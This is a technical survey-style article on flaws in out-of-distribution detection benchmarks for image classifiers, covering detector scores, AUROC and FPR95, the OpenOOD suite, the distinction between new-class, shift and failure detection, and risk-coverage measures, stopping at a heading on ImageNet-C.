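# Flaws in out-of-distribution benchmarks for image classifiers, and the use of ImageNet-C to compare detectors

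## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each image reaching a classifier an anomaly score. A high score is a sign that the image differs from the classifier's training data, so the classifier's label for it deserves little trust. Images from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term "out-of-distribution" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The 2016 paper also set the pattern for testing detectors, which is to run a classifier on its ordinary test images and on images from another source, then measure how well the score separates the two groups.

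Most claims of progress in the field depend on such comparisons, which are fragile. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the test set-ups of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some methods had been trained or tuned on the OOD test images.

Safety researchers want detectors because classifiers often fail silently. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical diagnosis model that confidently classifies difficult cases that it should pass to a person. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a system with a working detector can switch to a conservative fallback policy or defer to human judgment. The usual examples are self-driving cars and medical screening.

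### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier such as ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, works in stages. Its many layers turn the pixels of an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h(x)$. A final linear layer turns those features into one number per trained class. These are the logits:

$$f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$$

For ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, there are 1,000 logits. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

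$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$.

The probabilities must sum to one over the trained classes, so any photograph gets a trained label, even if none of them fits. That label can still have a high probability. Because softmax uses exponentials, a lead of 5 in the logits makes one class about 148 times as probable as another. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that may confidently label a crab "clapping", though the model's training data contains no crab-related concept.

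The top probability is still useful for detection, because a detector needs only a difference in ranking. In the noise experiment, real digits tended to get even higher top probabilities than noise images did. For a randomly chosen digit and noise image, the digit has the higher top probability 90% of the time.

### New classes and altered appearances

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally defines two ways that test images can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, the test images show classes that were absent from training, so the training and test sets share no labels. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, but the relation between image and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same.

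A photograph of a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, is an example of semantic shift for an ImageNet classifier, because none of the 1,000 classes fits it. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report finding one such photograph in ImageNet's validation set, labelled "electric ray". A photograph of an ostrich with heavy camera noise is an example of covariate shift, because "ostrich" is a trained class and is still the right answer. ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, contains only covariate shifts.

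Papers use "OOD" for either kind of image, or for both. The two kinds overlap in real test sets, because a collection of new classes from a different website usually differs from ImageNet in style and subject matter too.

### The scores

Most detectors in published comparisons are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from the features or outputs of an already trained network, called the backbone, without retraining it. In the formulas below, a higher score always counts toward flagging the image as out-of-distribution. Many papers use the opposite sign, so it is worth checking the convention before running their code.

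Three scores need only the classifier's outputs. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel presented at a conference in 2017, flags images whose top probability is low:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

The maximum-logit score skips the softmax:

$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$$

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits, though the largest dominate the sum:

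$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

All three scores rely on the tendency of OOD images to produce flatter logits, with a lower peak and higher values for the other classes, as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes. The scores differ in how much of that pattern they keep. For example, a three-class classifier might give one image logits of 6, 2 and 1 and another image logits of 3, −1 and −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both images, so both have a top probability of 0.976 and MSP cannot separate them. The maximum-logit scores are −6 and −3, and the energies are about −6.02 and −3.02, so both of these scores rank the second image as more anomalous.

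Liu and colleagues express the same point as an identity, in which the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. ID images tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so these differences partly cancel in the sum. They illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 test image and an image from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. This is one chosen pair, so it shows only that the cancellation can happen.

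Hendrycks and colleagues give a different argument for the maximum logit. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which look nearly alike, so a classifier may split its probability for an ordinary photograph among several similar classes. MSP then flags the photograph because its exact class is uncertain, even though the image is familiar. The gains they measured fit this account fairly well. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC (the ranking measure defined below) only from 90.08% to 90.22%. It raised the average from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a dataset of scenes.

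Two other scores ignore the logits and ask how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, a distance that counts less in directions in which the training features vary a lot:

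$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

In a results table, "Mahalanobis" could mean either the plain formula or the full version from Lee and colleagues, which also adds a small perturbation to each input and combines distances from several layers of the network. For a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the OOD set, the plain formula reached an AUROC of 93.92% and the full version 99.14%.

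The formula treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption statistically and rejected it for the features they examined. Their own score does without it. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

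$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest vector in the training set. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They found that nearest-neighbour distance performs poorly when a standard classifier's features are left unscaled.

Two newer detectors build on the energy score. ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the subspace in which the training features mostly vary, rescales this measure, and adds it to the energy. *ReAct* (2021) caps feature values at a threshold, for instance the 90th percentile of the values on ID data, then computes the logits and a score such as energy as before.

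### AUROC and FPR95

A detector in use needs a threshold, above which it flags the image. Comparisons mostly avoid choosing one by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often just AUC). The curve plots the share of OOD images that a detector flags against the share of ID images it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area beneath it has a much simpler meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image that should be flagged scores higher than a randomly chosen one that should not, with ties counting as half:

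$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{OOD}} > s_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{OOD}} = s_{\text{ID}})$$

Suppose four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD images score 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD score of 0.25 is above two of the clean scores, 0.5 is above three, and 0.7 and 0.9 are above all four. The OOD image scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81, which papers would report as 81%. A random score gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the detector puts more than half of the pairs in the wrong order.

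The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves it unchanged, as Wang and colleagues note. For example, a probability and its logarithm give the same AUROC. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not help in choosing a threshold for deployment.

The other common measure, FPR95, does fix a threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that it also accepts. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, used FPR95 early on and reported a fall from 34.7% to 4.3%. In the toy example, four clean images are too few for an exact 95%, so the detector has to accept all four. This puts the threshold just above 0.6, so the detector also accepts the OOD images at 0.25 and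 0.5, and the FPR95 is 50%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the highest-scoring clean images. If the clean score of 0.6 is changed to 0.95, the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.69, while the FPR95 rises from 50% to 100%. Real test sets are large enough that a single score has less effect, but a detector can still be better on one measure and worse on the other. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on a dataset of textures, replacing MSP with energy improved the FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened the AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%.

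Papers also differ in which images they call "positive". Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the term for ID images in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, while Zhang and colleagues use it for OOD images in version 1.5. Switching the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged, provided the sign of the score is switched too, but it does affect the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a third measure in many tables. AUPR also depends on how many images of each group the test contains.

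The switch can cause confusion about FPR95. The paper on version 1.5 defines it as the false positive rate at a 95% true negative rate. Read literally, that is always 5%, because the two rates sum to 100%. Someone who treats OOD as positive might instead compute the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the altered toy example, that gives 50%, while the usual definition gives 100%. Anyone combining FPR95 figures from two papers in one table should check the evaluation code first.

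### How a benchmark is put together

A benchmark needs one ID test set and several OOD test sets. The detector scores everything, and the evaluator computes an AUROC for each pairing of the ID set with an OOD set. OpenOOD v1.5 is the standard example. For ImageNet-1k it splits the 50,000 official validation images into a test part and a smaller validation part, on which users can choose settings such as $k$. The suite then looks like this:

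| Role | Source | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID test | ImageNet-1k validation set | 45,000 | The 1,000 trained classes |
| Near-OOD test | SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger parent collection |
| Near-OOD test | NINCO | 5,879 | New classes, every image inspected by hand |
| Far-OOD test | iNaturalist | 10,000 | Plants |
| Far-OOD test | Textures | 5,160 | Surface patterns |
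| Far-OOD test | OpenImage-O | 15,869 | Varied photographs from Flickr |
| ID validation | ImageNet-1k validation set | 5,000 | The 1,000 trained classes |
| OOD validation | OpenImage-O | 1,763 | Images held out from the test set |

Test sets are usually called "near" if their classes resemble the trained ones and "far" if they do not. Similarity in meaning is hard to judge against 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how hard they were for detectors. Yang and colleagues had grouped them differently in the original OpenOOD, with Textures, MNIST digits and SVHN as far-OOD and iNaturalist and OpenImage-O kept separate. A near-OOD average from 2022 therefore covers different test sets than one from 2023.

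For each group, version 1.5 reports a macro-average, the mean of the datasets' AUROCs. NINCO therefore counts as much as SSB-hard, which has more than eight times as many images. In the suite's "full-spectrum" variant, the in-distribution data also includes altered images of the classes the classifier was trained on, some of them from ImageNet-C.

On the ordinary version, with a ResNet-50 backbone, the detectors described above got these AUROCs, in percent:

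| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis (single layer) | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |

ViM beats MSP by more than seven points on the far sets but loses to it by almost four on the near ones. It could look like a large advance if tested only on far-OOD images, and until recently most papers tested mainly on those. The group averages also hide differences between datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance reaches 97.09% on Textures, compared with 82.43% for MSP, but MSP is ahead by two points on iNaturalist and by almost ten on SSB-hard. The Mahalanobis score gets 48.50% on SSB-hard, slightly worse than chance.

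The choice of test set matters just as much with stronger backbones. In 2026 Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a much more accurate classifier than ResNet-50. The best detector for each dataset had an FPR95 of 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO, and 65.0% on their own set of 655 images, which ImageNet's makers had mistakenly labeled as classes the classifier was trained on.

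## Deciding what the detector should flag: new classes, altered images or classifier errors

The AUROCs in the OpenOOD table measure how well a detector separates images of new classes from clean images of trained classes. Corrupted photographs of trained classes don't clearly belong to either group. For example, a detector of new classes should accept the noisy ostrich, while a detector of altered images should flag it. A detector of classifier errors should flag it only if the classifier no longer recognises the ostrich.

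Papers use the term "OOD detection" for all three aims. A comparison of detectors has to start by choosing one, because the choice determines which flags are correct and which are false alarms.

### The labelling rules and a worked example

Let $y$ be the true class of an image $x$, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of trained classes, $\hat{y}(x)$ the classifier's answer and $P_{\text{train}}$ the distribution of the training images. Write $z=1$ for an image that the detector should flag and $z=0$ for one that it should accept. The rules for new-class detection, shift detection and failure detection are then:

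$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \notin \mathcal{Y}\,]$$

$$z_{\text{shift}}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\,x \text{ does not come from } P_{\text{train}}\,]$$

$$z_{\text{fail}}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\,\hat{y}(x) \neq y\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can tell from a single image whether it comes from $P_{\text{train}}$, so evaluators label each image by where the file came from. They count ordinary validation images as in-distribution, and altered images or images from another collection as shifted.

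A classifier is always wrong about a new class, so all three rules flag new-class images. They disagree only about images of trained classes. Here are eight images with the scores that one detector gives them:

| Images | Scores | New-class detection | Shift detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, classifier correct | 0.1, 0.2 | accept | accept | accept |
| Clean, classifier wrong | 0.6 | accept | accept | flag |
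| Corrupted, classifier correct | 0.15, 0.3 | accept | flag | accept |
| Corrupted, classifier wrong | 0.7 | accept | flag | flag |
| New class | 0.5, 0.8 | flag | flag | flag |

For new classes, there are two images to flag and six to accept. The two score 0.8, which is higher than all six, and 0.5, which is higher than four of them. The detector therefore orders 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. For shift, there are five images to flag and three to accept, and the detector orders 11 of the 15 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.73. For failures, all four errors score higher than all four correct answers, so the AUROC is 1.00. A reader who saw only the 0.73 might discard the detector without learning that it separates errors from correct answers perfectly here.

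Without the two new-class images, the shift AUROC drops to 6/9, or 0.67, and the failure AUROC stays at 1.00. The new-class AUROC is undefined, because there are no new-class images left to flag. ImageNet-C has no new classes either, so a new-class test that uses it has to add images from another source.

### The case for each target

New-class detection suits a system that has to learn new categories over time. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues name data collection and continual learning as its uses, and a noisy image of an ostrich adds no new category if the system already knows ostriches. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark an altered photograph of a dog as unknown. They also note that systems usually withhold the classifier's answer on a flagged image, so a detector that flags every altered image discards the answers the classifier would have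 got right.

Shift detection is useful because it can warn an operator before errors occur. If a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital replaces a scanner, the accuracy measured on the old images may no longer hold. Labelling an image as shifted is also easy, because it requires neither a classifier nor the true class. The weakness is that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images can be unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs step by step. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, but the images don't clearly become OOD at any step. A set of images could be called OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen limit, but that definition depends on the classifier and doesn't label individual images.

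Failure detection, which means flagging the classifier's errors, best fits the goal of safety. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observe that papers on OOD detection usually say they aim to catch a classifier's errors but then test whether a score can tell datasets apart. Guérin and colleagues call detecting these errors "out-of-model-scope" detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based landing, uses the same idea but defines the scope more loosely, as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

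Failure labels have drawbacks too. They are specific to one classifier, so a new backbone requires new labels. Any errors in the original annotations also carry over to them. For example, if a photograph shows two objects from the training classes and the classifier names the one the annotator did not, the test counts its answer as a failure.

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) show how the targets relate. If a classifier were right about every image of a trained class, altered or not, failure detection would be the same as new-class detection. If it were right about all clean images and wrong about all altered ones, failure detection would be the same as shift detection. Real classifiers fall in between, and where they fall depends on how robust they are.

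### How many errors a perfect shift detector misses

In the worked example, a perfect shift detector would flag the three corrupted images and the two from new classes. These five include three of the classifier's four errors and two images it classified correctly.

Guérin and colleagues did this calculation on real data. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in-distribution sets and paired each with nine OOD sets: three of new classes, three of altered images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three of adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a detector that flagged every OOD image and accepted every in-distribution one. Even with the new-class sets, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, because it accepted every in-distribution image that the network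 got wrong. It caught a smaller share in the scenarios with altered or attacked images, where many of the images it flagged had been classified correctly.

The size of this gap depends on the mix of images in the test. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. If the test adds 10,000 new-class images, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 11,000 errors, or 91%. With 1,000 new-class images, it would catch 1,000 of 2,000, or half. So the 93% does not apply to other test sets, though the direction of the effect does.

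Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios, once with OOD labels and once with error labels, and the pairwise comparisons gave different results. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether features fall inside the ranges seen in training, had the highest recall of errors, but its recall did not stand out on OOD labels. The other five detectors ran at the threshold that gave the best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall), but nobody could know that threshold in deployment.

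### Judging the classifier and the detector together

Researchers often measure failure detection with a failure AUROC, computed from the labels $z_{\text{fail}}$. This comparison is fair as long as all detectors use the same classifier, because they are then tested on the same errors. Jaeger and colleagues point out that different classifiers make different errors, so their detectors are in effect scored on different test sets.

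Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong and its detector has a failure AUROC of 0.85. A change in training then causes 10 more errors, and the detector ranks these above every correct answer. If the old errors keep their 0.85 against the remaining correct answers, the failure AUROC rises to 0.925, so the detector looks better even though the classifier makes twice as many mistakes.

Risk-coverage measures avoid this by counting the errors that get through. Coverage is the share of images that the detector accepts at a threshold $\tau$. Selective risk is the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage:

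$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 P(\hat{y} \neq y \mid s \le \tau)\; dP(s \le \tau)$$

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC, for which lower is better, as the main measure for failure detection. Two years later, a group that included several of them showed that AURC gives far too much weight to the few errors that look most normal (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). An error at position $k$ in the ranking, counted from the lowest anomaly score, adds $1/j$ to the selective risk at every position $j$ from $k$ onward. Among 1,000 images, an error in first place therefore weighs about eleven times as much as one in the middle.

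In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, one system had the more accurate classifier and the better failure ranking, but the other had the better AURC. This happened because a handful of the 446 errors had very low anomaly scores. Those images had ambiguous or wrong labels.

Their replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), uses the probability that an image is both wrong and accepted:

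$$\text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 P(\hat{y} \neq y,\; s \le \tau)\; dP(s \le \tau)$$

An error in first place now weighs only twice as much as one in the middle. The integral also has a simple meaning. Draw two images at random: AUGRC is the probability that the classifier gets the first one wrong and the detector gives it the lower anomaly score. The second image is either a correct answer or another error, and adding up these two cases gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy:

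$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{fail}})\, a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

In the example with the extra errors, AUGRC worsens from 0.0185 to 0.032, as it should. The formula also shows that, at a fixed accuracy, AUGRC falls linearly as failure AUROC rises. Both measures therefore rank post-hoc detectors on one backbone in the same order, so AUGRC is unnecessary for that comparison. The choice matters when a comparison includes retrained classifiers, or when it covers one detector at different levels of corruption, because accuracy changes from level to level.

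Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets with both measures. The top three changed on five of the six.

### Does anything beat the maximum softmax probability?

FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, is the largest of the early failure-detection studies. It covers six datasets, including animal photographs from camera traps, tissue slides and a set built from ImageNet. Its shifts include new classes, unseen subtypes of trained classes, and the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types, applied to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at five severities. Jaeger and colleagues tested twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

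No score from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. These baselines were plain MSP and a version that averages the probabilities over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. The results for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 show the pattern. The figures are AURC times 1,000, so lower is better:

| Detector | Clean test images | Corrupted images | New classes from CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) |
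|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14.2 | 69.0 | 238 | 456 |
| Maximum logit | 23.5 | 79.0 | 226 | 452 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.4 | 83.4 | 219 | 470 |

MSP performs best on clean and corrupted images, where the failures to detect are misclassified images from trained classes, but both alternatives beat it on the new classes from CIFAR-10. Across the whole study, scores designed for OOD detection did best on new classes that look very different from the trained ones, and softmax baselines did better on nearly everything else.

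The study also shows why the comparison should include the classifier's accuracy. ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to predict the probability of the true class, had a better failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the 50-run version of MSP. But training for those random runs had made the classifier more accurate, and MSP did better on AURC, where lower is better. It scored 5.23 against ConfidNet's 5.32 on CIFAR-10, and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100.

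Even these results would have understated MSP without a correction for rounding. Many of a confident network's top probabilities are so close to 1 that 32-bit precision rounds them to exactly 1, so images with different scores become tied. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's failure AUROC was 85.85% in 32-bit precision and 94.90% in 64-bit. On the ImageNet-based set, it rose from 88.88% to 94.35%. These gaps are larger than many published improvements, so anyone using MSP as a baseline should convert the logits to 64-bit before the softmax, or divide them by a constant first.

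Averly and Chao tested classifiers with different architectures and training methods on ImageNet-1K. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the clean images that the classifier gets right, then measured separately how many misclassified clean images, altered images and new-class images it accepted. The usual FPR95 sets the threshold to accept 95% of all clean images, and the difference matters at ImageNet's error rates. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of the validation images correctly, so a threshold that accepts 95% of all the images must accept at least about four-fifths of the misclassified ones, even if the detector scores every correct prediction above every error.

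Maximum softmax probability (MSP) detected classifier errors well on both clean and altered images, often better than newer scores. The best detector differed between clean and altered images and depended on the classifier. The errors that remained on altered images were easier to detect when the classifier was more robust.

Yang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe this literature as unanimous that no modern detector surpasses MSP at failure detection. Guérin and colleagues found that adding ReAct to either MSP or energy helped, most clearly with error labels. MSP also loses its lead in FD-Shifts when the failures come from very different new classes.

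A later benchmark supports the narrower version of the claim. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked scores by both AURC and AUGRC on four small-image datasets, so the flaw in AURC cannot explain their result. Simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at detecting ordinary misclassifications, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Other families of scores were best at detecting new classes, and the best families varied with the network and with how far the new classes were from the trained ones.

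### A new-class score can rise without better detection of new classes

The difference between the two targets helps to explain where some reported gains come from. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, using new-class photographs that they had picked by hand from ImageNet's parent collection to resemble ImageNet in style. They computed AUROCs with new-class labels and again with failure labels. Some of their averages, in percent:

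| Detector | Clean and new-class images: new-class AUROC | Clean and new-class images: failure AUROC | ImageNet-C and new-class images: new-class AUROC | ImageNet-C and new-class images: failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 86.9 | 55.5 | 80.8 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 52.3 | 76.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 | 46.4 | 70.7 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 51.9 |

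On clean and new-class images, the maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points with new-class labels and loses by 2.8 points with failure labels. Both tests use the same images, and the detector should flag the new classes in both, so the reversal comes from the clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The detector should flag these only under failure labels.

The new-class AUROC splits into two parts. If $a$ is the share of trained-class images that the classifier gets right, then, ignoring ties:

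$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} = a\,P(s_{\text{new}} > s_{\text{right}}) + (1-a)\,P(s_{\text{new}} > s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A detector can raise the second part by giving misclassified images lower anomaly scores. In the worked example, suppose the scores of the two misclassified images of trained classes fall from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.12 and 0.18, and all other scores, including those of the new-class images, stay the same. The new-class AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1.00, while the failure AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.69.

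Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit and MSP ranked the new-class images almost identically, and that MSP was slightly better at keeping correctly classified images on the normal side. The maximum logit's advantage came from ranking misclassified ImageNet photographs as more normal. This hurts a detector meant to catch classifier errors, but it helps one meant to flag only new classes, because flagging a misclassified photograph of a trained class would then be a false alarm.

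To address this, Jaeger and colleagues had already proposed leaving misclassified clean images out of new-class tests. This keeps only the first part of the formula, which compares new-class images with images that the classifier handles correctly. But the in-distribution set then depends on the classifier, so results for two backbones no longer use the same images. Reporting both parts of the formula separately keeps all the information.

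### Requiring the detector to accept corrupted images

New-class detection becomes hard when the images to accept are corrupted, as the ImageNet-C columns of the table show. MSP does little better than chance, and nearest-neighbour distance ranks the corrupted image as more anomalous than the new-class image in about 60% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues found that the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD's full-spectrum variant. MSP's AUROC dropped from 76.02% to 60.79% on the near sets and from 85.23% to 72.32% on the far ones. MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level grouping of the classes, lost the least. Its AUROC fell from 72.85% to 66.17% on the near sets, which moved it from three points behind MSP to five points ahead.

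Training on altered images helped. The post-hoc detector SHE had a near-OOD figure of 61.21% on an ordinarily trained network and 69.66%, the best in the study, on a network trained with AugMix, which alters the training images.

Classifier errors explain part of the drop, which Zhang and colleagues read as a sign that detectors flag altered images that they should accept. The standard classifier was right about only 54.35% of the trained-class images in this test, compared with 76.18% in the ordinary one, so it got nearly half of the images that a detector had to accept wrong. MSP tends to flag such images, and the full-spectrum rule counts each of those flags as a false alarm. A low full-spectrum score can therefore mean either that a detector is too sensitive to harmless changes or that it detects classifier errors. A failure AUROC on the same images would help to tell which.

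In another variant, Lee, Yang and colleagues (*Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, 2026) applied 15 corruption types at the highest severity to both ImageNet and the new-class sets, reasoning that fog or sensor noise affects everything a camera sees. Detectors that compare an image with stored training statistics, such as Mahalanobis distance, ViM and nearest neighbours, fell to an AUROC of around 0.5. Their own method, DART, re-estimates the direction that separates trained from new classes as images arrive, and it beat the other methods by at least nine points. However, half of every incoming batch in the main tests came from new classes, which gave DART an advantage the other methods lacked.

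### Whether a classifier has the information to detect new classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach of detecting out-of-distribution images by their distance from the training features or by the classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose. Neither is the same as coming from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the formula will change this. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both.

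In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. To test whether a better formula could help, they trained a linear classifier to separate in-distribution from OOD images using features from ImageNet networks. This "oracle" uses information unavailable to real detectors, but it still could not fully separate the harder sets. With features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five points below perfect.

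Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they use every feature dimension. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the dimensions that best distinguished a particular OOD set, which raised its AUROC by over ten points on average. But the dimensions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so nobody can choose the right dimensions without knowing what the new images will look like.

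Logit-based scores failed in two ways. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several trained classes, which lowers classifiers' confidence. The AUROC was only around 0.6 when these photographs were the in-distribution set and ImageNet-OOD was the out-of-distribution set. Networks also assigned as much confidence to the "striped" images in the Textures set as to ordinary photographs, so detection was close to chance.

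Li and colleagues also tested common remedies, including an added "everything else" class, which worked only for new objects similar to that class's training examples. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other" recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters, which resemble porcupines, one of its known classes.

Modelling the density of the training data does not solve the problem either. Suppose in-distribution values are normally distributed around 0 and OOD values around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, yet a value near −2 almost never comes from the OOD group. Detection depends on the ratio of the two densities, and the OOD density is unknown. On real ImageNet features, Li and colleagues found that detection improved as they made a density model steadily worse.

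These experiments show that the errors are real, but not that they are irreducible. The oracle was linear and read only the network's last feature layer, so a non-linear detector or one that reads earlier layers might better separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. Detectors can also work well in practice despite a mismatch in principle. Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained an FPR95 of 1.2% on iNaturalist with post-hoc detectors of the kind that Li and colleagues criticise. Li and colleagues also accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

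The strength of the objection also depends on the detection target. Uncertainty about a photograph of several objects is a false alarm in new-class or shift detection. In failure detection it may be justified, because the classifier's single answer is more likely to differ from the annotated label. Confidence about a striped texture is an error for all three targets.

Outlier exposure, one of the remedies they tested, trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of foreign images. For a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection on most new-class sets but reduced accuracy on altered images of trained classes by over 10%. A comparison that reports only new-class AUROCs would not show this loss of accuracy.

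## What ImageNet-C contains and what it can test

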